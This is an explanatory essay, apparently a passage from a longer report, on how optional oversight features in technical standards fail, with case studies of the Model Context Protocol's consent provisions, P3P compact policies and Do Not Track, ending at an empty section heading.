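# Why oversight features in interoperability standards get ignored or stripped

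## Optional controls in technical standards, and how they fail

An interoperability standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together. For example, any browser can open nearly any page because browser makers and website operators follow the same specifications. Such a specification mostly defines the form and order of messages. Some standards also contain oversight provisions, which let a person or institution see, limit, approve or stop what a system does. Examples include a browser setting that asks websites not to track the user, a log that an auditor can read, and a dialogue in which an AI application asks permission before it deletes a file.

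Many of these provisions are optional controls, meaning that products still work together if a developer leaves one out or a recipient ignores it.

### Who writes standards, and why nobody has to follow them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes standards for how computers exchange data across the internet and publishes them as numbered RFCs. Anyone can take part, and *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) describes participants as individuals rather than company delegates. They decide by "rough consensus and running code", which means shared engineering judgement plus experience with working software. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages and browsers, and calls the finished ones Recommendations. Its members are organisations, whose representatives draft the texts in working groups. ETSI, a European body for telecommunications and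 related technology, publishes more than 2,500 standards a year. Software companies also develop specifications in industry foundations such as the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project whose work includes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

These standards bodies usually cannot make anyone implement what they publish. Alvestrand disclaims any attempt to mandate a standard or police its use; the text only sets out what developers must do if they claim to follow it. ETSI, in *Understanding standards*, adopts the World Trade Organization's definition of a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not mandatory". W3C's process rules bind its members, according to an edition since replaced (W3C, 2023), but they govern how members take part in the work, not what their products contain. Nottingham (2024)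 writes in *There Are No Standards Police* that nobody can penalise a developer for violating even the strongest requirement in an internet standard.

Nottingham also defends voluntary adoption. If adoption were compulsory, companies and governments would fight much harder to capture the committees, and a bad specification would do more damage. Voluntary adoption lets the market reject a committee's mistakes. It is also among the most important rules that rival companies must follow to cooperate in a standards body without legal risk under competition law.

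Developers conform to standards mostly because their products have to work with everyone else's. A shop that wants customers on the web, for example, has to publish pages that browsers can read. Governments can add a second incentive. In the European Union, harmonised standards are written at the European Commission's request and are voluntary. But a manufacturer that follows one can claim what ETSI calls "presumption of conformity" with the essential requirements of the relevant law, and so avoid costly approval procedures in each country.

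But the need to interoperate gives implementers little reason to include oversight provisions. A browser maker that mishandles page layout will soon hear from its users, but if it leaves out a privacy request, every page will load as before. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) observes that the features that do interoperate are often only those with some value to the people who build and deploy the protocol. Oversight provisions tend to benefit someone else, such as users or regulators. Large implementers can also decline to support a feature. MDN's *Web standards*, a reference page for web developers, says that browser vendors who disagree with a feature are unlikely ever to implement it.

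### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Specifications mark the strength of each rule with a small set of capitalised words. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), better known as RFC 2119, defined these words for the IETF, and other standards organisations have since adopted them.

MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation. Bradner accepts that developers may sometimes have "valid reasons" for not following it, but they must first understand and weigh the full implications. MAY marks a free choice, so one vendor can include the feature because its customers want it, and another can leave it out.

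Bradner does not list valid reasons for a departure or name anyone to whom a developer must justify one. Developers can treat cost or a deadline as a reason, and an outsider cannot easily tell a considered decision from neglect. For MAY, Bradner also requires products with and without the option to be ready to work with each other. This is sensible for most features, but it means that a product without an oversight control stays connected to all the others.

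Bradner leaves standards writers some room to use MUST more often. He wants the word used sparingly, where products need it to interoperate or where it limits behaviour that could cause harm. His example of harm is a computer resending data too often, which is a problem for the network rather than for a person's rights, but a working group could still argue that a consent prompt or an audit log limits harm. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, which oversees the IETF's standards work, has moved slightly in that direction. IESG (2025) accepts the keywords for operational requirements such as mandatory logging. It also tells writers not to choose SHOULD merely to avoid committing to a MUST, and to explain what goes wrong when a developer ignores a SHOULD.

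A MUST can also be conditional. Under MCP, a server that supports tools MUST declare that it does. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) counts such requirements as optional because a developer can avoid them by not adopting the feature. That is a broad reading, since the requirement fully binds developers who do adopt the feature.

*Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarified that the key words carry their defined meanings only when capitalised. The overview of the Model Context Protocol adopts that rule, but then states in lower case that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The sentence may still be a requirement, since the IESG points out that a text can state one without any keyword. But a developer looking for hard requirements could reasonably overlook it.

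### Signals, declarations and enforced controls

The keywords indicate how strongly a specification calls for a control, but not how the control works.

A householder who wants no advertising can put up a sticker that reads "No leaflets". The sticker is a signal, a message that states a preference and relies on the recipient to act on it. A leaflet company can print "We respect stickers" on its website, in wording the trade has agreed on. This is a declaration, a statement that a party makes in a standard format about its own behaviour. If it is true, it helps the householder decide whom to trust, but its weakness is that the company is describing itself. The householder can also fit a locked box that opens only to the postal carrier's key. The lock is an enforced control, which works whether or not the company respects stickers.

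A system fails open if it proceeds when a required check cannot run, and fails closed if it refuses to proceed. For example, if a postal carrier's key to a locked box breaks, the carrier can fail open by leaving the post on the doorstep or fail closed by taking it back to the depot. Failing open keeps the post moving, but it lets anyone who can break the key bypass the lock.

Legal enforcement makes these categories less distinct. If the town fines companies that ignore stickers, the sticker is still a signal and still blocks nothing, but companies have more reason to obey it. A court can likewise punish a false declaration. The weakness of a signal or a declaration therefore depends partly on outside enforcement, and a standards body controls only the format.

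### Five ways a control fails

If a standard makes a control optional, developers can leave it out of their products, and users then have nothing to turn on. Yang and colleagues found an example in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose official Python software development kit did not send the recommended notice that a server's tools had changed.

A control can also be implemented but carry false information. This happened with P3P, a W3C format that let browsers read websites' privacy policies, when websites published codes that misdescribed their practices.

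An optional control can also fail when the recipient gets accurate information and ignores it. Most websites did this with Do Not Track, a browser request not to track the user across the web.

An optional control may never reach the recipient if the message carrying it goes through an intermediary, which is equipment or a service between sender and recipient that can pass on, change or drop messages. Thomson and Pauly describe this problem in internet telephony, where new message fields don't reliably reach the other end because some relay equipment does not ignore fields it doesn't recognize.

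Lastly, the people who maintain a standard can remove the control from it. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecated Roots, a feature that helped define the boundaries of an AI application's workspace. Roots will keep working for at least twelve months, but the maintainers advise against adopting it in new implementations.

One failure can lead to another. When few developers build a control, maintainers have a defensible reason to delete it, and when recipients ignore a signal, developers have little reason to keep sending it. But these failures need different remedies. A conformance test, which checks whether an implementation does what the specification requires, would catch a missing control, but it would pass a recipient's false statement that was in the right format.

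### How the Model Context Protocol works

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces text but cannot open a file or change a calendar by itself. MCP, which the AI company Anthropic proposed, is a common way to connect a model to programs that can.

The host is the application that runs the model. Examples in the Model Context Protocol's documentation include Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers the model tools, which are functions such as querying a database or sending a message. It can run on the user's machine or a remote one. Inside the host, a separate client handles communication with each server.

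The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that servers should be extremely easy to build and that hosts take on the complicated work, including enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorisation decisions. The full conversation also stays with the host. This protects privacy, since a server receives only what the host sends, but it makes it hard to verify from the server's side whether the user was consulted. The protocol's overview acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its consent principles at the protocol level.

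Most developers use MCP through a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that implements the protocol in a particular programming language. The maintainers count nearly half a billion downloads a month across the four main SDKs. *MCPGuard* (2026) traces how an SDK usually handles an incoming message. The SDK decodes the message, checks its form, applies the rules of the session and passes it to the developer's own code. An SDK can check the form of each message correctly and still permit a sequence of messages that the specification forbids. If an SDK omits a rule, every product built on it will lack that rule too, unless a developer notices and adds it.

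The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a neighbouring standard, by which AI agents hand tasks to one another.

### One tool call from request to effect

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to cancel Thursday's meeting with Ana. The assistant is the host and is connected to a calendar server. The steps below follow the message flow in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and note where a person could be consulted.

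1. The client requests a list of tools. The server returns the name and description of each one and the inputs it takes, and one of them is a tool for deleting events. *The host could ask the user whether the assistant may use this server, and which of its tools.*
2. The host gives the model the user's request together with the tool descriptions.
3. The model selects the deletion tool and fills in the meeting's identifier. So far it has only produced text, and the calendar is unchanged.
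4. The host receives the model's choice. *It could show the user the tool and the inputs, and wait for a yes.*
5. The client sends the call to the server. On a company network the call may pass through a gateway, which can refuse it. Under the July 2026 version, calls over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can make that decision without opening the message. From the name alone it can tell that a deletion is coming, but not which meeting.
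6. The server can carry out the call at once, or it can reply that it needs more input. *It could ask, for example, whether to cancel for all six guests.* The host puts the question to the user, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached.
7. The server deletes the meeting, and the guests receive a cancellation. The result goes back through the client to the model, which reports to the user. A log would let somebody review the call afterwards, though it would not call back the cancellations.

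The user knows different things at each of these points. At step 1, the user answers before anyone knows what the assistant will do with the tool. At step 4, the user can see the exact request but understands the tool only through the description its server's developer wrote. At step 6, the server may have the best information about the consequences, and its developer decides whether it sends the user a question. The server gets back a field marked "accept", which does not prove that a person read the question.

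MCP's maintainers made the confirmation at step 4 a SHOULD, which means it is recommended but not required. The call has no required field that records whether the host asked the user, so a server can receive the same message whether the user approved the request or never saw it.

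## P3P: privacy policies that browsers could read

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let a website declare what it did with visitors' data in a format that a browser could read and act on. W3C (2002) issued version 1.0 as a Recommendation in April 2002. The P3P working group included privacy advocates, technology companies, data protection commissioners and e-commerce companies.

The project grew out of political pressure in the United States. In the mid-1990s, Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, took an interest in online privacy. Websites were posting privacy policies, but these were too long to be much use. Reading each visited site's policy once a year would take one person an estimated 244 hours, according to *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, Lorrie Cranor's 2012 account of what went wrong with P3P. Cranor, a computer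 scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent much of seven years on the P3P 1.0 specification, so she knows the history firsthand but also has a stake in how people judge it.

Early supporters imagined browsers that would read websites' privacy policies for users and even negotiate over the terms. The working group dropped negotiation, largely because it was complicated to build and companies showed little interest, leaving only a way for websites to describe their own privacy practices.

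### Full policies and compact policies

A full P3P policy is a file in XML, a text format that software can parse. Most of it is multiple choice. For each set of data, the website's operator picks from 17 categories, 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient and five retention periods.

*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the idea with a shopper called Claudia, who has told her browser to warn her whenever a site asks for her telephone number. At the checkout, her browser reads the shop's policy, finds that the shop collects telephone numbers and shows her a warning that explains how the shop will use hers. She can then complete the order or cancel it.

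A website that leaves a purpose out of its P3P policy is representing that it will not use the data for that purpose. Policies also MUST NOT contain false or misleading statements. But Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues acknowledge that P3P has no technical means of making websites follow their policies, and they leave enforcement to laws and self-regulatory programmes.

A compact policy is a summary that covers only cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores in a browser and reads back later. The website sends the summary with the cookie, as a string of short tokens. For example, OUR means that only the company and its agents receive the data, and TEL means the company uses it for telemarketing. A final letter can show that users have a choice, so TELo means telemarketing unless the user opts out. With this summary, a browser could evaluate a cookie immediately, without fetching a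 file first.

Compact policies were optional, but *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) quotes the rule that a website using them "MUST make these statements in good faith". The site also had to publish a matching full policy. Unless it declared that it collected nothing identifiable, its compact policy needed at least one token for each of five subjects: users' access to their data, purpose, recipient, retention and category of data.

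### How Internet Explorer filtered cookies

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6, the most important implementation of P3P, in August 2001, before the standard was final. Its cookie filter relied on compact policies. Netscape 7 also supported P3P, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did.

The filter was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the one whose page the user is visiting. An advertising network, for example, can use them to recognise the same browser on many different websites. At the default setting, Internet Explorer handled a third-party cookie as follows:

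1. It checked whether a compact policy had arrived with the cookie. If not, it rejected the cookie.
2. If there was a policy, it compared the tokens with a list of unsatisfactory combinations. Microsoft (2001) defined a cookie as unsatisfactory if its policy declared that the website used personally identifiable information for secondary purposes and gave the user no choice.
3. If it found such a combination, it rejected the cookie. Otherwise it accepted it.

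The browser treated first-party cookies more gently. If one had an unsatisfactory policy, the browser kept it only for the current session.

Suppose an advertising network places a cookie through a news site. It uses people's email addresses for marketing, passes them to other companies and offers no way to opt out. It has four options:

| Compact policy sent with the cookie | What the tokens mean | Internet Explorer's response |
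|---|---|---|
| NON CON UNR IND ONL (valid and true) | We use your email address for marketing, share it with companies whose practices we don't know, keep it indefinitely and give you no access to it | Rejects the cookie |
| None | Nothing | Rejects the cookie |
| NOI CUR OUR STP NAV (valid, but false for this company) | We keep nothing that identifies you, use your page visits only to provide the service, share them only with our agents and delete them afterwards | Accepts the cookie |
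| HONK (meaningless) | Nothing | Accepts the cookie |

The last string is a real one that Facebook was sending in 2009. It worked because, as Leon and colleagues found, the filter ignored tokens it did not recognise and did not check for missing required tokens or contradictions between tokens.

The filter ignored values it didn't recognize, which is often sensible in a protocol because it lets old software cope with later additions. But it also accepted any policy that contained no value it recognized as bad, so a policy made up of nonsense words passed. A company with poor privacy practices lost its cookie if it told the truth or sent no policy, but could keep the cookie by sending almost any other string.

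Users were unlikely to notice. According to Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) Standards Support Document*, which covers versions 7 to 11, the browser downloaded a full policy only when a user asked to see it, and did not tell users when one was missing. Cranor informally polled her audiences and found that almost nobody outside privacy circles had heard of P3P or knew what the browser's blocked-cookie icon meant.

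### Who adopted P3P

By October 2001 web companies were already complaining about the filter, as eWEEK's *IE* (2001) reported. In an online chat, *Internet Explorer Privacy Features*, Microsoft staff advised developers who relied on cookies to deploy P3P. That December a developer posting as jesso2000 (2001) told a W3C mailing list that the browser was still blocking their company's cookies after a week of research and testing.

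Some of these developers had nothing to do with advertising. Internet Explorer could treat a page inside a frame as a third party even when it came from the same server as the page around it, so an ordinary website could lose its own cookies. In *P3P sucks* (2007), a programmer complained that Internet Explorer 7 gave no useful debugging output, noted that the browser checked only the compact policy, and explained how to unblock the cookies.

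Full policies spread slowly. Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *P3P Deployment on Websites*, rechecked sites from a 2003 survey. The share with a P3P policy rose from 10.25% of the 5,739 sites that responded in 2003 to 13.59% of 5,414 sites in February 2006. Government, news and children's sites accounted for the growth. Adoption fell slightly among shopping sites, and from 31% to 25% on one list of popular sites.

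P3P adoption rose most sharply among US government sites, from 2% to 32%. Cranor, Egelman and colleagues think this was probably due to the E-Government Act of 2002, which required agencies to post machine-readable privacy policies. Even so, about two-thirds of the government sites they reached in 2006 had no P3P policy.

### What the compact policies contained

In August 2010 Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. Most of the addresses came from the cache of a privacy-oriented search engine, and the researchers added popular sites, advertising networks and sites with a privacy seal. They could not compare every policy with what the company did, so they wrote software to check each policy for invalid tokens, missing tokens and tokens that contradicted each other.

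The researchers found errors in the compact policies of 11,176 sites, or 34%. Large hosting companies inflated this number, since six domains produced nearly 40% of the faulty policies. Counted by domain, the error rate was 24%. Of the 100 most-visited sites, 48 sent compact policies, and 21 of those contained errors. Microsoft's own site used an invalid token. Among sites certified by TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals, 34% of the compact policies had errors, and TRUSTe later acknowledged that it did not routinely check them.

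Seventy-nine percent of all the sites lacked the full policy that P3P required, so their users had no authoritative P3P policy to consult if they wanted to know more than the tokens conveyed.

The study's most quoted figure is that 98% of the invalid policies left cookies unblocked at Internet Explorer's default setting. This is good evidence that the filter was weak, but not that websites meant to deceive it, because more than 99% of the error-free policies passed too. The browser would have judged only 381 of the 33,139 policies unsatisfactory. Most of the companies that sent policies may have had good practices. But a company with bad practices had no reason to send an honest policy, since the browser would block its third-party cookies whether it sent an honest policy or none.

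Many websites had copied their policies. The string CAO PSA OUR appeared 2,756 times and made up nearly a quarter of invalid policies. It was never valid because it has no retention or category tokens. Leon and colleagues traced it to Microsoft's own support website, which recommended it as a fix for the frame problem. Microsoft removed the page shortly after the study came out.

Another string, which appeared 4,360 times, came from a 2002 post on the publisher O'Reilly's blog, where it was presented as a way to let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". The researchers counted this string as error-free because it contained none of the errors their software could detect. They then checked 30 of the websites that used it by hand. They found no privacy policy at fifteen, and none of the policies at the other fifteen properly matched the tokens. The true rate of false declarations was therefore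 probably well above 34%.

### Accident or evasion

Leon and colleagues attribute some errors to honest mistakes. Administrators swapped letters, writing OPT for OTP, or used CUS, a token that seems to come from an early draft of the standard. Others combined contradictory tokens, such as one for collecting no identifiable data and another for collecting email addresses. Websites with some of these contradictions were relatively likely to also have a full policy (35% for those involving the no-identifiable-data token), which suggests that they were trying to comply.

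Other policies are hard to explain as mistakes. Amazon's consisted of one invented token, AMZN, and its film database IMDb sent IMDB. By 2010 Facebook had replaced HONK with DSP LAW, two real tokens that cover dispute resolution but disclose nothing about data. Only about 7% of the sites with invalid or missing tokens had a full policy, compared with 27% of the sites with no errors. The researchers conclude that most errors came from administrators who wanted to get past the filter and did not consider whether their policies were accurate.

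That conclusion covers two kinds of behaviour. A company that invents a token has probably worked out how the filter operates, but a developer who pastes three tokens from a Microsoft help page to fix a broken frame may not realise that they are a statement about privacy. The result for users was the same in both cases, but nobody knows how many sites belong in each group, because the researchers inferred motives from the strings and did not interview anyone.

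The advertising networks are a partial exception. Only 11 of the 75 checked sent compact policies with their opt-out cookies, but just one of those policies had an error, and six of the networks had full policies. The sample is tiny, though, and a policy without errors can still misdescribe a network's practices.

### The 2012 dispute and the missing regulators

After the study, Facebook changed its compact policy to read "Facebook does not have a P3P policy. Learn why here", followed by a link. Google sent a similar statement that began "This is not a P3P policy!" Internet Explorer treated these disclaimers as compact policies with no unsatisfactory tokens and accepted the cookies.

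In February 2012, news that Google had been circumventing cookie controls in Apple's Safari browser drew attention to this practice as well. Cranor published a blog post about it, and two days later Microsoft's Dean Hachamovitch published another, "Google Bypassing User Privacy Settings". Cranor argues that Google's string was a P3P policy, and a deceptive one, because P3P is code for computers and Google sent the string where browsers expect a policy.

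Several companies and industry groups replied that circumventing the filter was acceptable because P3P was dead. Facebook explained on its help page that W3C had suspended work on the standard years earlier and that most modern browsers did not fully support it. Both points were fair, but the disclaimers were useful only because Internet Explorer still ran the P3P filter. A company that considered the standard dead could have sent no policy.

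Regulators had grounds to act, since officials from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, and the FTC had already challenged companies over deceptive privacy policies written in ordinary prose. Yet as of June 2012 Cranor knew of no public enforcement action over P3P anywhere. Private plaintiffs brought a class action against Amazon, which a court dismissed in December 2011, largely because they had not alleged harm. A judge let one claim in a revised complaint go ahead the following June. Plaintiffs also sued Facebook and Google in 2012.

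By then W3C had long since stopped developing P3P. It closed the working group in 2006 because too few companies were taking part, and published version 1.1 as a note rather than a finished standard. It marked that note as retired on 30 August 2018 and warned against implementing it.

### Why P3P failed

Cranor blames a lack of incentives and enforcement. By the time W3C finished the standard in 2002, government pressure had eased and most companies had lost interest. Microsoft's filter then supplied an incentive, and compact policies spread among companies that depended on third-party cookies. But the filter rewarded them for sending a policy whether or not it was true, and no regulator punished false ones. She concludes that any future standard with a real reward for adoption will also give companies a strong reason to misrepresent themselves, so it will need enforcement.

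Others thought P3P was too complicated. Before the standard was finished, Andy Oram, an editor at O'Reilly, predicted that its complexity would lead to errors or disuse (Oram (2000), in *Promises, Promises, Promises*). One check of 14,720 full policies gives this some support, as 73% contained syntax errors. However, Cranor, Egelman and colleagues found that most errors did not stop software from assessing a site's overall level of privacy. Cranor accepts that website administrators confused some of the terms, but points out that P3P was not very complicated compared with other protocols.

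Complexity can explain the swapped letters and the contradictions, but not AMZN. A more serious design problem was that compact policies were too simple. A full policy can state that a company shares anonymous preferences but keeps contact details to itself. A compact policy puts all the data and all the uses into one list, so the same company appears to share everything. An honest company could have its cookies blocked because the format overstated what it shared. This gave even honest companies a reason to misstate their practices, which enforcement alone would not have removed.

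Oram's main objection was political. He argued that P3P rested on promises that nobody enforced, and that the companies backing it hoped to avoid regulation. He thought the prospect of P3P may have helped persuade the FTC to endorse self-regulation in 1997. Other privacy advocates called P3P an excuse to delay enforceable rights. Its supporters answered that they had always meant it to complement the law. Cranor's own account of companies losing interest once the pressure eased fits the critics' view of the companies' motives. However, it does not show that Congress would have passed a privacy law without P3P.

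Cranor and Oram both think that declarations are worth little unless someone checks them, but they disagree about whether a standard is worth having at all. The evidence favours Cranor's explanation of P3P's failure, with the crude compact format as a contributing cause.

Leon and colleagues expected that companies would have corrected faulty policies if Internet Explorer had rejected them, but warned that errors software could not easily detect might then increase. The O'Reilly string, for example, was already correctly formatted but false. MCP tool annotations, the risk labels that servers write about themselves, could be false in the same way.

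W3C's next privacy project, Do Not Track, relied on a signal from the browser instead of a declaration by the website.

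## Do Not Track: a request that websites could ignore

Do Not Track (DNT) added a short message to every web request a browser made, asking the recipient not to track the user. Each company that received the message decided how to respond.

In 2007 ten US consumer groups called for a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the Do Not Call list for telemarketing, but nobody built it. Two years later the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm wrote a browser add-on instead. Hoyt (2020) recounts in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* that it sent two requests with each page visit. One asked companies to stop using the user's behaviour to choose advertisements, and the other asked them to stop tracking. Soghoian wanted both because many advertising firms let people opt out of tailored advertisements but kept tracking them. Browser makers later adopted a single request, and advertisers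 and privacy advocates spent years arguing over which of the two it meant.

### How the signal worked

DNT was a header field, one of the short lines of information about a request that a browser sends when it fetches a page. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final version of the specification, defines two values. "DNT: 1" means that the user prefers not to be tracked on this request, and "DNT: 0" means that the user allows it. A browser MUST NOT send the field if the user has chosen neither. Websites may interpret its absence as they see fit, unless a law requires otherwise.

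Suppose a user who has turned DNT on opens a newspaper article that carries an advertisement from an advertising network. The browser sends "DNT: 1" to both the newspaper and the network. The network can ignore the signal, record the visit as usual but show an advertisement unrelated to the user's history, or show an advertisement and keep no record. In all three cases the article loads with an advertisement beside it, and the user cannot inspect the network's databases to find out what it recorded.

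The specification gave companies a way to answer the request. A website could publish a status file at a fixed address, which a browser could read before fetching anything else, and could add a reply field called Tk to its responses. The answer was a single character: N for "not tracking", T for "tracking", C if the company believed it had the user's consent, and D if it was disregarding the request. A company that used D had to explain in its privacy policy when it disregarded requests. The status file could also name the rules the company claimed to follow and link to an outside audit.

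But this answer was a declaration, like a P3P policy, and a browser could not distinguish a false N from a true one. Fielding and Singer also don't specify what a company must do when it receives "DNT: 1", so a company could read the header correctly, answer T and keep tracking without violating the protocol. The W3C working group meant to put those obligations in a second document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, which was the subject of most of the disputes.

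### Who sat at the table

Browser makers added the Do Not Track setting before a standard for it existed. Mozilla added it to Firefox in January 2011, Microsoft and Apple followed within three months, and Google added it to Chrome in November 2012. W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group first met in September 2011. Its participants included the browser makers, advertising and technology companies such as Yahoo and Adobe, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other advocacy groups, researchers from Stanford, and a representative of Europe's data protection authorities. More advertising trade associations joined during 2012.

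Governments followed the group's work closely. According to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), the chairman of the FTC and a European commissioner addressed the group in January 2012. A month later, at a White House event, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade groups, promised to start work on honouring browser signals and expected to finish within nine months.

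The engineering went fairly well. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that took part, reported in *Is a Do Not Track Agreement Possible?* that most participants thought the message format was nearly settled, but their views on what a website should do in response were far apart.

Advertisers mostly understood DNT as "do not target", meaning that a company would stop using the user's browsing history to choose advertisements but could keep collecting it. Privacy advocates and the FTC wanted "do not collect". *The Trouble with ID Cookies* (Narayanan and Mayer, 2012) described these visions as vastly different and reported little movement towards resolving them. In April 2013, nineteen months after the first meeting, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Brookman, West and colleagues, 2013) still had only a provisional definition of "tracking", marked as lacking consensus, and its binding text left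 the word out.

The EFF argued that stored data is a risk even if nobody uses it for advertising, because governments can demand it, companies can change their policies, and supposedly anonymous records can turn out to be traceable. Advertisers answered that they needed detailed records to detect fraud, prove to clients that advertisements had appeared, and satisfy auditors, which by one account meant keeping records for up to seven years. The group never agreed on how much data companies needed to keep. The body that audits advertising measurements usually expected them to keep data for a year, but its president told the group that it had waived this rule when companies asked for privacy reasons.

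The one serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2012, when the EFF, Mozilla and Stanford participants proposed sorting users into groups of at least 1,024 people with similar interests. A company could aim advertisements at a group without being able to single out anyone in it. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but insisted on still giving each browser a unique identifier to do it, which advocates would not accept.

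### The advertisers' counter-proposal

In June 2013 Peter Swire, a law professor who had become co-chair, circulated a single text for the group to amend, known as the June Draft. The DAA and its allies submitted a rival text later that month. According to W3C's memorandum, the two differed as follows for a user who had turned DNT on:

| | June Draft | DAA proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as tracking | Keeping or using, after the page has loaded, any record that can be tied to a user or device | Keeping or using a list of the sites or pages a user visited across unrelated websites, tied to a user or device |
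| Cookies with a unique identifier | Only where a permitted use, such as security, requires one | Allowed |
| Profiles of the user's interests | Only for permitted uses | Allowed once the company deletes the addresses of the pages |
| Advertisements based on those profiles | Not allowed | Allowed |

Shane Wiley of Yahoo illustrated the profiles with a browser, identified by cookie number 1234, that might have a score of 4 for interest in off-road vehicles and 14 for intending to buy flowers. Under the DAA's text, a company could watch a DNT user read about flowers, raise the score, delete the page addresses and then show the user advertisements for florists, and none of this would count as "tracking". Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), a law firm's summary, explains that users who wanted to stop such advertisements would have had to use the industry's existing opt-out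 as well. That opt-out was a cookie, so users who cleared their cookies could lose it.

Swire and his co-chair, Matthias Schunter of Intel, rejected the proposal on 15 July 2013. They wrote that under the proposal, the DNT signal would not change targeting or collection. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla had preferred the June Draft. Even the Online Publishers Association, whose members relied partly on advertising revenue, worried that people who turned on DNT would not expect to keep receiving targeted advertisements.

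The DAA's supporters had one strong argument, that companies would adopt their text but not the June Draft. Nobody could force a company to honour DNT, so a strict standard that advertisers refused to implement would protect no one. But companies would have adopted the DAA's text largely because it required so little of them. Swire had warned the group about this kind of "null" standard months earlier.

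### The industry leaves

Mayer resigned from the group that summer, and Swire stepped down as co-chair. On 17 September 2013 the DAA withdrew. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), gave the industry's account in a letter to W3C. He wrote that after two years the group had not defined the harm it wanted to prevent, the word "tracking", the limits on unique identifiers or the effect of a user's choice. He argued that W3C was built to find consensus on technology, not public policy, and that Swire had thrown out its procedures to get the result he wanted. He could quote Mayer, an opponent, who had also complained of an "absence of process".

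Swire (2013) replied the same day. He listed the meetings and calls the group had spent on the DAA's ideas, so many that consumer advocates had complained. He also noted that the co-chairs had explained their decision in about 40 pages. In his view, people who lose an argument on substance tend to criticize the process. He no longer saw any text that both wings of the group would actively support.

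Some other advertising associations stayed at first, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), which represents companies that place advertisements on other companies' websites, later left too. The NAI wrote in *It Is Time to Move On* that the group had shrunk from nearly 70 participants to barely a dozen individuals, some with a competitive interest in the outcome. In June 2014 the DAA asked W3C to drop the effort (Associations Now, 2014).

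W3C carried on for more than four years. In August 2015 the signal's specification became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites developers to implement a text. On 17 January 2019 Jia (2019) announced for W3C that the group had closed because adoption had not proceeded. Fielding and Singer's text became a note rather than a standard, and they cited insufficient deployment and no sign of planned support from browsers, third parties or anyone else. A draft of that explanation had blamed a lack of W3C members willing to implement DNT, but Seltzer, W3C's strategy lead, suggested that too few websites were willing. That seems closer to the truth, since all the major browsers were sending the header by 2018, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018).

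### Internet Explorer 10 and the meaning of a default

On 31 May 2012, while the working group was still arguing, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 in Windows 8 would send "DNT: 1" unless the user switched it off. Lynch, Microsoft's chief privacy officer, wrote in *Advancing Consumer Trust and Privacy* that it was the first browser to do so. In June the working group reached consensus that browsers should not send the signal by default. Microsoft kept its plan but made the setting more visible. People setting up Windows 8 could accept "Express Settings", which included DNT, or choose "Customize" and turn it off (Lynch, 2012).

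Fielding, who was editing the DNT specification, responded in September with a change to Apache, the server software that then ran about 60% of websites according to The Register (2012). The new lines in Apache's configuration file, which Apache Lounge reproduced, made the server delete the DNT field from Internet Explorer 10 requests before passing them to the website's own code. Unless website operators removed those lines, their code never received the DNT signal from Internet Explorer 10 users, even those who had considered the setting and wanted it on.

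Fielding reasoned that DNT could not enforce itself. In remarks quoted in IAPP's *Web Software to Ignore DNT by Default Setting* (2012), he argued that it protects nobody unless recipients believe that "a real human being" set it. If a browser sends the signal for everyone, website operators learn nothing from it about any particular visitor and have an excuse to ignore it altogether. The advertising industry agreed, and a DAA statement in The Next Web's *Ad industry body says IE10's Do Not Track setting is not appropriate* (2012) called the default the browser manufacturer's choice rather than the user's.

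Microsoft believed that privacy should be the default and that people should consciously decide to share their data. It cited its own survey, reported by Out-Law News, in which 75% of PC users in the US and Europe wanted it to turn DNT on. The survey is weak evidence because Microsoft was using it to defend its own product decision. But Microsoft's position exposed an asymmetry in the specification. Someone who never opens the browser's settings has neither accepted nor refused tracking, yet websites could treat the lack of a choice as permission wherever the law did not forbid it.

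Both sides also had commercial interests. Fielding worked for Adobe, which ClickZ's *Online Advertising, BATNAs & the Failure of Do Not Track* lists among the three largest companies in digital marketing and analytics. Soghoian thought Microsoft was really attacking Google's advertising revenue. Lynch admitted in ClickZ's *Microsoft Do Not Track Move Stuns Privacy Partners* that Microsoft's own advertising business did not yet respond to DNT signals.

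Fielding was right that recipients who are free to refuse a request will look for reasons to doubt it, and Microsoft gave them one. But the specification he helped write allowed a company that distrusted a particular browser to answer D and explain why in its privacy policy. That was more open than the rule he added to Apache, which deleted the request without telling the user.

### How many people asked, and how many companies listened

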